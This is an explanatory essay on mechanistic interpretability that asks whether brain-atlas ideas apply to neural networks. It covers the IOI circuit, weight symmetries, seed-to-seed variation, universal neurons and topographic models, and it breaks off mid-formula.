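# Do neuroscience analogies hold for neural networks? Recurring functions, changing components and the anatomy of the brain

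## What is compared, and the argument in brief

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to explain how the networks compute their outputs. Much of its vocabulary comes from neuroscience, including "regions", "lesions", "specialised areas" and "atlases". *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, lists tools that neuroscientists have also brought to artificial networks, among them the tuning of single neurons and the ablation of circuits (switching parts off to see what fails). It adds that machine-learning researchers often reinvent such tools when they don't borrow them.

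Brain atlases work because healthy brains of one species share a layout. An anatomist who has found the primary visual cortex at the back of one human brain can expect to find it there in the next. Researchers cannot start by assuming that two neural networks share a layout. Two training runs with the same design and data can produce models that do the same job about equally well, and only experiments can show whether the parts that do it match.

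### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard description of a transformer's internals for interpretability, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses.

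Each token starts out as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, and each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum at each text position is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, but it makes each layer's output available to all later layers. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

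The attention block consists of attention heads that run side by side. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer, then after attention the stream is

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

This is a sum, so the order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect the result. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Elhage and colleagues split this work into two separable parts. The attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the head takes information from, and a second set of weights determines what the head copies from them and in what form it writes the copy.

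MLP neurons work on one position at a time. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's activation as $\sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$, a weighted sum of the normalised residual stream $x$ plus a bias $b$, passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The neuron scales its output vector $w_{out}$ by this activation and adds the result to the stream. We can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds to the stream.

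GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers label each head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. GPT-2 medium, the next size up, has 98,304 MLP neurons.

Heads and neurons are components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a component as a place where computation happens, in contrast to a feature, which is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses, such as whether the current sentence is in French. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task.

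### What a random seed changes

Training starts from random weights and usually runs through the data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Researchers can test how much depends on these choices by training the same model again with a new seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did this in *PolyPythias* (2025), with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same code, data and settings, but the seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so two runs train on different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order.

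Other researchers change less between seeds. In the transformer experiments of *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed sets only the starting weights and the data order stays fixed, which the paper describes as common practice. So "a different seed" can mean a somewhat larger or smaller change, depending on the study.

Training from the same seed can also produce different networks. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 retrainings of an image generator with identical starting weights, data order and training noise. The runs differed only in the order in which several graphics processors added up rounded numbers. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6 per cent of their norm, and by 33 per cent in one run.

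### One task and the roles in its circuit

Later arguments repeatedly use the example of indirect object identification, or IOI. In this task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

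Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main roles, in the order in which the computation runs, are these:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which signals that the name is a repeat.
- Induction heads deliver the same signal by another route. An induction head normally continues repeated patterns: where A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, it raises the score of B. It depends on previous-token heads, which record at each position what the preceding token was. In IOI its output serves as a pointer to the first "John".
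- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the next group of heads away from that name.
- Name-mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The remaining classes include heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that take over name-moving when the name movers are disabled.

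To find heads with this role, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced one head's contribution along one path with its value on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell. Using this technique, which they call path patching, they identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as direct contributors to the right answer. To check that these heads copy names, they fed each one the internal representation of a name, as if the head were attending to that name alone, and counted how often the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three heads scored above 95 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

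Neither test refers to a layer or head number, so one can run both on any other transformer and see which of its heads pass, if any. In the rest of the discussion, a component's "functional role" means what it does, as established by a test, regardless of where it sits. In GPT-2 small the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, but the definition of the role doesn't require those locations.

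### Parcels

Neuroscientists call the division of a brain into areas with distinct properties a parcellation, and each area a parcel. The property can be cell structure, connections, or the response to some task. Researchers usually align scans of many people to a common template, draw the boundaries there, and apply the finished map to other people's scans. There is no single agreed map. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses six language parcels in the left hemisphere, taken from an overlap map of 220 people. It compares them with the areas of a separate anatomical atlas and counts an area as a match if more than a quarter of its volume falls inside a language parcel. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) divides the cortex into 400 parcels and also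 reports results for seven large networks. A parcel on any of these maps is a location in the brain, even if the map was originally based on a functional test. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to a language model, where parcels are clusters inside Gemma2-2B, each with a functional name and a description.

### Ancestry and convergence

The current expectation that one network's parts will turn up in another goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. The third of its three claims about neural networks is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues noted that others had suggested universality before, and they presented all three claims as speculative. They compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the third of which turned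 out to be badly wrong. They acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. Neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, had appeared in several image-recognition networks of different design.

They were clear, though, that how researchers study neural networks depends on universality. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a sort of periodic table of visual features and catalogue them across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. The paper compares this to a world where every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, and asks whether anyone would seriously study more than humans and a few domestic animals.

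In a rough 2021 note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah likened universality to convergent evolution. He also described "brain regions" in networks and a comparative anatomy of models, but warned readers to take all of it with a big grain of salt.

The choice of convergence as the comparison matters because biologists distinguish it from homology, which is similarity due to common ancestry. A human arm and a bat's wing contain corresponding bones because both evolved from the forelimb of a shared ancestor. Convergence is similarity that arose independently. Dolphins and bats both echolocate, to use Olah's example, but they did not inherit the ability from a common ancestor.

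A model and its fine-tuned copies (copies that a developer has trained further) share ancestry in the strict sense. Head 9.6 of the copy began as head 9.6 of the original, whatever the extra training did to it. Two seeds trained from scratch have no such link, because their starting weights are separate random draws. If both develop a name-mover head, training has produced the same thing twice. "Functional homology", the looser phrase for matching parts by their role, is then closer to what a biologist would call convergence. The two seeds do share an architecture, but a standard architecture only determines how many heads there are and how they connect, not which of them will move names. The corresponding brain areas of two people, by contrast, are homologous in the full sense.

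Olah cautioned that the famous cases of convergent evolution concern capabilities, such as flight, and that it is no surprise when networks trained on the same task converge in capabilities. Universality is a claim about the networks' internals. For whole circuits, he thought the best biological parallel might be the same mutation arising several times independently, which is much more specific than two animals both evolving flight.

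### What "the same" can mean

Two networks can be the same in one respect and different in another, and disputes about universality easily run the respects together. Neuroscience has a standard tool for this. David Marr, who studied vision, held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels: the computational level (what the system computes, and why), the level of representation and algorithm (in what form it holds the information, and by what steps it proceeds), and the level of implementation (which physical parts carry out the steps). Gurnee and colleagues refer to Marr when they separate four kinds of universality. Their scheme in effect splits his middle level in two. Applied to IOI and two separately trained models, it looks like this:

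| Marr's level | Kind of universality | What the two models would share |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Functional | Both score "Mary" above "John" |
| Representation and algorithm | Algorithmic | Both detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other |
| Representation and algorithm | Representational | Both hold the position of the first "John" in their activations |
| Implementation | Implementation | Both have individual heads that specialise in copying names |

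Gurnee and colleagues point out that all four are usually matters of degree. Implementation universality, in the last row, requires single components to specialise in the same way, but they can be in different positions. A model with a name mover at 9.6 and another with one at 10.2 would meet this requirement.

Location gets its own heading in a scheme by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify carrying a finding from one model over to another. He took his cue from neurophysiologists, who compare cells across animals by gene expression, function, timing and connections. His five axes of correspondence are:

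- Functional: components in both models pass the same test. Heads that meet the definition of an induction head turn up in models of various sizes.
- Developmental: the components emerge at a similar point in training. Several specialised circuits begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens.
- Positional: the components sit in the same place, either absolutely (always layer 3) or relatively (always about halfway up). Induction heads tend towards similar relative depths.
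- Relational: the components stand in the same relation to others. An induction head works together with a previous-token head, in whatever model one finds it.
- Configurational: the function goes with a particular region or shape in the space of weights or activations. Trott offers only a template for claims of this kind. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) may come nearest to an example: its two-dimensional maps, computed from how the attention heads respond to individual tokens, have much the same overall shape for four seeds, and it describes that shape in terms like "anterior", "posterior" and "fin".

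Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The other axes add detail and confidence, but circuits can be more consistent on one than on another. In his test, previous-token heads formed at similar times across seeds, but where they formed was much less consistent.

### The argument

In these terms, the case against a straightforward transfer of brain anatomy to neural networks goes as follows.

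1. Roles recur. Networks of different sizes and seeds contain components that play the same functional roles.
2. Components differ. Which components play a given role changes from one training run to the next.
3. Brain anatomy is stable. A given brain area sits in roughly the same place in every healthy member of a species.
4. Therefore parcels defined by place do not transfer to trained networks, while parcels defined by function may.

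The first two premises are compatible because they concern different levels. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), a typical source for the first, followed the IOI circuit through training in models of several sizes and found that the overall algorithm remained stable even where individual heads changed. For the second, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would end up with the same attention heads. They found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable.

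"Components differ" can mean two things. The weak reading is that the role has moved to a different head, which rules out only positional correspondence. For example, the name mover is head 9.6 in one run and 10.2 in the next, and a researcher who repeats the test will find it. The strong reading is that the second network has no counterpart to the head, because it spreads the work over many heads or does it some other way. That would rule out implementation universality as well, and a parcel defined by function would have no single component to correspond to. Bali and colleagues compare each head with the most similar head anywhere in the same layer of the other run, so a low score on their measure can't be explained just by a changed head number within that layer.

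The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a map by place is useful only if it holds for the next individual. Neuroscientists need a map to do this when they lay a group atlas over a new person's scan, but someone studying a single network does not. A map of GPT-2 small by layer and head number stays correct for that network, and it may also serve for fine-tuned copies if further training hasn't rearranged what they inherited. The last line of the argument includes "may" because a role that recurs on one task is still far from a division of the whole network. Defining a parcel by function requires a procedure, either a test or a clustering method, that finds the corresponding components in each new network.

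## Why a component's position means little in a trained network, and what happens when position is made to matter

The label 9.6 refers to head 6 of layer 9. Only the layer number matters to the computation, because head 6 could swap places with any other head in its layer without changing the output. A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input is called a symmetry of the network. Symmetries are enough to make premise 2 of the argument true in its weak reading, since head numbers within a layer are arbitrary and the same role can appear under a different one.

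### Swapping neurons and heads

Take a small MLP with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons and one output. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

- Neuron 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and has output weight 3.
- Neuron 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and has output weight −2.

For the input (2, 1), neuron 1 gives 3 and neuron 2 gives 2, so the output is 3·3 − 2·2 = 5. If we swap the neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, neuron 1 gives 2 and neuron 2 gives 3, and the output is still −2·2 + 3·3 = 5. If we swapped only the incoming weights, the output would be 3·2 − 2·3 = 0.

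The general version uses a permutation matrix $P$, which only reorders the entries of a vector:

$$(W_{out}P^\top)\,\sigma(PW_{in}x + Pb) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b).$$

The equation holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before applying $\sigma$ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orderings. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits.

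This makes it risky to compare two networks position by position. The toy network and its swapped copy compute the same function, but if we average their weights by position, we get a network with two identical neurons that outputs 2.5 instead of 5.

The same goes for attention heads, whose outputs the layer simply adds up. Twelve heads can stand in 12! = 479,001,600 orders, and each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers can be reordered independently of the others. The number of relabellings is therefore

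$$(12!)^{12} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{104},$$

all of which give the same model. (In some newer designs several heads share part of their weights and have to move as a group, which lowers the count but doesn't change the point.)

Training also doesn't normally favour one head number over another. All heads in a layer get their starting weights from the same random distribution and are trained by the same rule, so before training starts, each is equally likely to end up with a given role. If training from two different seeds produces exactly one name mover in layer 9 each time, the chance that it has the same head number both times is 1 in 12. Fine-tuned copies of a model are the exception, because they inherit its heads.

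### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has even more freedom than the neurons. Neurons can only trade places, because the nonlinear function treats each one separately. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so the whole coordinate system can turn. Let $R$ be a rotation. Multiply everything that enters the stream by $R$, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$, which reverses the rotation:

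$$(W_{read}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{read}\,x.$$

Every coordinate of the stream has changed, but every later computation receives the same numbers as before. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the residual stream having no privileged basis. A finding about "coordinate 37" of the stream is therefore about one particular set of weights.

The symmetry depends on how a transformer rescales the stream before each block reads it. Dividing by the vector's length preserves the symmetry, since a rotation leaves length unchanged. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, but one can move those factors into the next weight matrix. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of all coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The symmetry then covers only rotations that leave this direction unchanged, unless one builds the subtraction into the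 matrices that write to the stream.

Training can also make the axes matter. With plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training. This is not true of Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (1, 0) into a step of (1, 0) times the learning rate. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam turns it into (1, 1) times the learning rate, a step about 1.4 times as long. Adam may therefore partly break the rotation symmetry, and some features may line up with single coordinates. But it applies the same rule to all coordinates, so which coordinate a feature lines up with is still arbitrary.

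Brains have constraints that work against these symmetries, and Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, describe which biological details break which symmetries. Firing rates can't be negative, and this breaks rotation symmetry. In their example, two neurons must represent two independent variables. If activity uses energy and can't fall below zero, the code that uses the least energy gives each neuron one variable, because a rotated code, which mixes both variables in both neurons, needs more activity. This holds only for inputs in which, roughly, extreme values of the two variables occur in all combinations. Breaking permutation symmetry requires constraints that differ from neuron to neuron, and Whittington and Dorrell's main examples are wiring length and genetic cell types.

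### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Even a perfect pairing of neurons between two networks might match the wrong units, because a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space that is spread over many neurons. A network can hold more of these directions than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a layer has to represent three concepts with two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative. It can use directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, a later component takes the dot product of the layer's activity with that concept's direction and treats negative results as zero. When only the second concept is present, its check gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which count as zero. If the second and third are both present, the activity is (−1, 0) and each of their checks gives 0.5 instead of 1. Two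 neurons can therefore represent three concepts, provided the concepts seldom occur together.

The first neuron in this example responds to all three concepts. A map that labelled it with only one of them would be wrong, and so would a lesion study that switched it off to find out what that one concept does. Hundreds or thousands of neurons allow a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much smaller than in two dimensions.

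Interpretability researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each of a model's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. Features then replace neurons as the unit of analysis, but they are hidden units of the autoencoder, so their order is arbitrary for the same reason that the order of MLP neurons is.

### Layer order, and what matching can undo

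The order of layers matters because a head can use only what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. GPT-2 small's name movers in layers 9 and 10 can depend on S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, but not the other way round. For the same reason, a transformer with only one attention layer can't pair an induction head with the previous-token head it depends on. These constraints apply only to the order of components, so a three-step chain can still sit at many different depths in a 12-layer model.

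The entries at a language model's input and output also have fixed meanings. If two models use the same vocabulary, the same entry stands for "Mary" in both, however much their inner layers differ. In a convolutional image network, which applies the same small filters at every point of the image, each unit has a filter number and a place in the picture. Only the place in the picture means the same thing in every training run.

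Researchers can reverse a relabelling by matching one network to the other. They run the same text through both networks, score how similar each head in one is to each head in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For the residual stream, they fit the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other. Any difference that remains after the best possible relabelling is a real difference between the networks. Symmetry doesn't determine how common such differences are, and only retraining experiments can measure this.

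Some real differences between networks also have no effect on behaviour. Whittington and Dorrell point to linear networks, in which very different weights can compute the same function. A penalty on large weights removes this freedom and ties the weights to the function. How much two runs really differ can therefore depend on other terms in the training loss as well as the task.

A comparison that allows any rotation of a population's activity can also be too permissive, because it can miss a distinction that is obvious in single cells. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of place cells and grid cells, two kinds of neuron involved in navigation. Place cells typically fire at one spot in a room and grid cells at many spots in a hexagonal pattern, and they serve different purposes. But if we reduce each population's activity to a few dimensions, the results look very similar.

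### Why areas of the cortex have addresses

Cortical neurons can't be rearranged just by relabeling them, because each one is a cell with a position and physical connections. At least three causes determine what is located where in the cortex.

Chemical gradients first give the future areas of the cortex their rough positions. In the embryo, signalling molecules spread from sources at the edges of the developing cortex, so their concentration varies across it and switches on different genes in different places. Biologists have shifted the borders between areas in mice by changing these gradients.

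Incoming fibres also link position to function in the cortex, because signals from the eyes arrive at the back and signals from the skin further forward. When experimenters redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway, the auditory cortex developed maps of edge orientation, which are normally found in visual cortex. The timing of development is also similar across individuals. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* describes how the cortex matures in stages, from sensory and motor regions to association regions. It contrasts this with the training of recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves), which is often unconstrained.

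Keeping neurons that work together close to each other also saves space and energy, because it shortens the axons that connect them.

Wiring cost depends only on the distances between neurons, so it would be the same for a brain and its mirror image. By itself, it can favour putting face-selective neurons next to each other, but unlike gradients and incoming fibres, it can't determine which part of the cortex those neurons occupy.

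A language model's standard training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token and includes none of these causes. The recurrent networks that neuroscientists use as models of cognition usually lack them too. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) makes this point about spatial embedding and wiring costs.

### Networks trained on a sheet

Some researchers have made position matter by adding a wiring cost to training. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) reported that an image network trained this way developed separate regions for faces and objects, similar to those in the monkey brain, and suggested that minimising wiring cost might be enough to explain such regions.

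Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended the idea to early and late stages of vision. They took ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and gave the units of nearly every layer fixed positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They set the size of each sheet from human anatomy, for example 13 square centimetres for the layer that stands in for primary visual cortex. The training loss was the sum of a task term and a spatial term. The task needed no labels: the network learned to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same photograph. For each layer, the spatial term was

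$$SL = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, D), \qquad D_i = \frac{1}{d_i + 1},$$

where $r$ lists how strongly the responses of each pair of units correlate and $d_i$ is the distance between the units of pair $i$. The term is small if nearby units respond alike and distant ones don't.

With this addition, an early layer formed a smooth map of edge orientations, including pinwheels, points around which the preferred orientation rotates. A late layer formed patches selective for faces, bodies and places. The number and area of these patches did not differ significantly from those in brain scans of eight people. However, the network also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked. It also had a large central place patch flanked by face patches, an arrangement not found in people.

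The spatial term wasn't sufficient on its own. No maps formed when its weight was zero, and the maps deteriorated when its weight was very high. When Margalit and colleagues replaced the label-free task with ordinary object classification, the early map remained but the late layer had no category patches. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to video and maps of motion direction.

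Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied almost the same spatial term to a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. Each attention or MLP block outputs a vector of 784 numbers, which they arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. They shuffled the arrangement separately for each layer. Without the shuffling, the model satisfied the spatial term by passing the same pattern up through all the layers.

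Units that respond more to verbs or to nouns then formed clusters. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 when neighbours have very similar values. TopoLM scored 0.48, a control model identical except for lacking the spatial term scored 0.11, and a group map from brain scans of 22 people scored 0.96. Blurring the model's activity to imitate a brain scanner raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 but also raised the control's to 0.60, so the unblurred scores are better evidence. The clusters appeared for concrete words (0.80) but hardly at all for abstract ones (0.23), a contrast that an earlier brain study had found in people. In another test, TopoLM's language-selective units did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, as human language areas do.

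Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, changed the connections without changing the loss. An attention head normally computes its attention pattern by comparing a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, using the score $QK^\top$. The Topoformer uses $QMK^\top$, where $M$ links each key unit to a pool of nearby query units on a grid. It also restricts each unit in the attention output to input from nearby units. The larger of their models, based on the older language model BERT, developed smooth maps on which sentences about living and lifeless things produced different patterns, as did concrete and abstract sentences. Grammatical contrasts produced weaker patterns. When Rathi and colleagues tested the same model with verbs and nouns, few or none of its units responded reliably to the difference.

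These maps don't remove superposition. Binhuraib and colleagues found that the Topoformer's activity for different categories overlapped heavily, much as in ordinary models, and that the maps showed small deviations from a shared pattern rather than a separate hot spot for each topic. The maps also don't fix the positions of attention heads. The Topoformer has just one head per layer, which Binhuraib and colleagues chose so that the maps would form within a head. TopoLM has 16, but the spatial term applies to their combined output, so the heads can still be swapped without changing the loss.

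Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues penalized wiring more directly, in work the University of Cambridge announced in 2023. They placed the units of a recurrent network in a three-dimensional space and added a penalty on connections that grows with their strength and length. The penalty also depends on how easily signals can pass between the two units through the rest of the network. The networks still learned to solve an inference task, and their layout shared several features with primate cortex. They had modules with many short connections and a few long ones between them, and units with similar functions lay close together. Individual units still responded to mixtures of task variables.

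For the image and language networks, the price of a map was usually small but measurable:

| Network | Test | With spatial constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues: ResNet-18 | Recognising objects | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Rathi and colleagues: TopoLM | BLiMP: telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Rathi and colleagues: TopoLM | GLUE: a set of language-understanding tasks | 0.68 | 0.65 |
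| Rathi and colleagues: TopoLM | Brain-Score: predicting recorded brain activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Binhuraib and colleagues: Topoformer | GLUE, on a scale of 100 | 75.3 | 76.9 |

Rathi and colleagues suggest that TopoLM's gain on GLUE may come from the spatial term helping to prevent overfitting. On next-word prediction, TopoLM did slightly worse than its control, with a loss of 3.08 against 2.97. The Topoformer's control also has a single head per layer. A standard version with several heads scored 78.1, so giving up the extra heads lowered the score almost as much as the topography did. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, consider the loss of recognition performance in earlier topographic networks a serious problem. They attribute it to the absence of temporal dynamics and build their own maps in networks of spiking neurons.

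Smoothness also fails to produce some of the brain's maps. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned people as they looked at body parts and objects (*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*). They found a gradient in the left lateral visual cortex that follows how closely each item is tied to action, with hands and tools near each other. In his doctoral thesis, Cortinovis reports that topographic models reproduce parts of the organisation of the lower (ventral) visual cortex but consistently fail to produce this gradient. He proposes adding constraints related to behaviour.

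### Absolute place or relative arrangement

An atlas requires the map that forms in one network to recur in others. This could mean that the face patch always lies in the same corner of the sheet, or that it can lie anywhere but is always next to the body patch.

Margalit and colleagues trained their network from five seeds, and the relative arrangement was fairly consistent. Orientation map smoothness ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 in the macaque. Pinwheel density varied little, from 2.0 to 2.3 per unit area, but stayed below the macaque's value of about 3.1. Selectivity for faces tended to occur with selectivity for bodies (0.63 to 0.71, where 0.5 means no relation) and apart from selectivity for places (0.14 to 0.26). Turning the sheet upside down would change none of these numbers, so they are good evidence that the relative arrangement recurs but no evidence that any feature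 recurs at the same position on the sheet.

Training also didn't have to create the layout from nothing. Convolutional networks share their filters across the image, so placing units arbitrarily would probably make a smooth map impossible. Margalit and colleagues therefore began with a trained network and placed units that respond to the same part of the image near each other. They swapped neighbouring units until nearby ones responded alike to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and started the real training. A unit's position on the sheet does therefore indicate which part of the image it responds to, but because the researchers assigned it that way.

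There is even less reason to expect fixed places in TopoLM. Rathi and colleagues assigned units to grid positions at random, and their spatial term depends only on distances, so a map with verbs at the top left scores the same as its mirror image. They compared only one topographic model with one control, so their comparison doesn't show how much the layout varies between seeds. The exact starting positions may not matter much for whether clusters form. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) rebuilt the original topographic vision network with evenly spaced units instead of randomly placed ones, and the spatial term worked equally well.

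Researchers can also add the map after training. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) fitted a smooth two-dimensional map to the internal representation of an image network. The map was organised by animacy and real-world size and had regions for faces and scenes. Because the fitting leaves the network unchanged, position on this map does not affect what the network computes. Doshi and Konkle take the result as support for the view that face and scene regions in the brain belong to one continuous space of objects, rather than being separately specified modules.

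Absolute position mattered in networks that were given a brain's geometry from the start. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes recurrent networks that had a spatial layout taken from the human brain and learned a cognitive task under biological constraints. Only the spatially embedded networks predicted the brain activity that scanners record in people, and only when the regions had their true arrangement. A general tendency of neighbours to behave alike was not enough. The geometry shaped the networks early in training, and they lost part of it as they learned the task. The researchers supplied the locations, as gradients and incoming fibres do in an embryo.

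## Networks retrained from different random seeds

If a researcher compares a neuron or attention head with every candidate in a second network and finds no match, the premise that components differ is true in both its strong and weak readings.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an image-recognition network from different starting weights and looked for units whose activity correlated across the copies. Some units had close counterparts in the other copies, and others had none. Gurnee and colleagues summarize the finding as networks learning the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. This means that a group of units in one copy can carry the same information as a group in another, even if no single unit matches.

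### Neurons with a counterpart in every run

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They used five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models that researchers at Stanford had trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they computed the correlation between its activity and that of every neuron in the other four models of the same size, over 100 million tokens of text. They then averaged the highest correlations from each of the four models.

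With 98,304 candidates per model, a neuron could have a fairly good match by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with artificial units, which they made by randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. These units carry roughly the same information as the layer but don't line up with its neurons. The "excess correlation" is the average best match among real neurons minus the average best match among artificial units. A neuron that averages 0.80 with real neurons and 0.25 with artificial units has an excess of 0.55, which is above the 0.5 cut-off Gurnee and colleagues use to call a neuron universal.

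In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed the 0.5 cut-off, about 1.3 per cent. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, so a different one would change the percentages. Whether a neuron had a good match depended little on which of the other four models they searched. A neuron's best and worst scores across those models differed by only 0.05 on average.

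Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Many responded to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, or to a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that represents one thing.

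Superposition is a plausible reason the other 96 to 99 per cent of neurons fail the test, because a second run could represent all the same concepts but mix them differently across its neurons. The low percentages are good evidence against matching single neurons across runs, but weak evidence that the models represent different things. Gurnee and colleagues also conclude that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

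Across seeds, whole layers were more alike than single neurons. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as years, became more common from about the middle layer onward. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumbered them. A layer-by-layer description of GPT-2 medium would therefore apply across seeds, even though a list of its individual neurons would not.

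### A stability score for attention heads

Bali and colleagues (ICML 2026) carried out the largest comparison of attention heads, training 1,210 transformers of 26 kinds. Twenty-four of these kinds cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP blocks (with or without) and optimiser (Adam or AdamW). They trained each of the 24 from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two kinds are 12-layer models with the design of GPT-2 small, one for each optimiser, which they trained from 5 seeds each on 9 billion tokens.

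They compared heads by their attention patterns. For a given prompt, a pattern is a table of how much attention each token pays to itself and to each earlier token. The entries refer to tokens, so they mean the same thing in every model, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. The score takes four steps:

1. Run the same prompt through two models and compute the cosine similarity between the pattern of one head in the first model (the anchor) and that of one head in the same layer of the second.
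2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second model and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat for every other model of the same kind and average the results.

For head $h$ of anchor model $m$, with $N$ models and a set of prompts $P$, this gives

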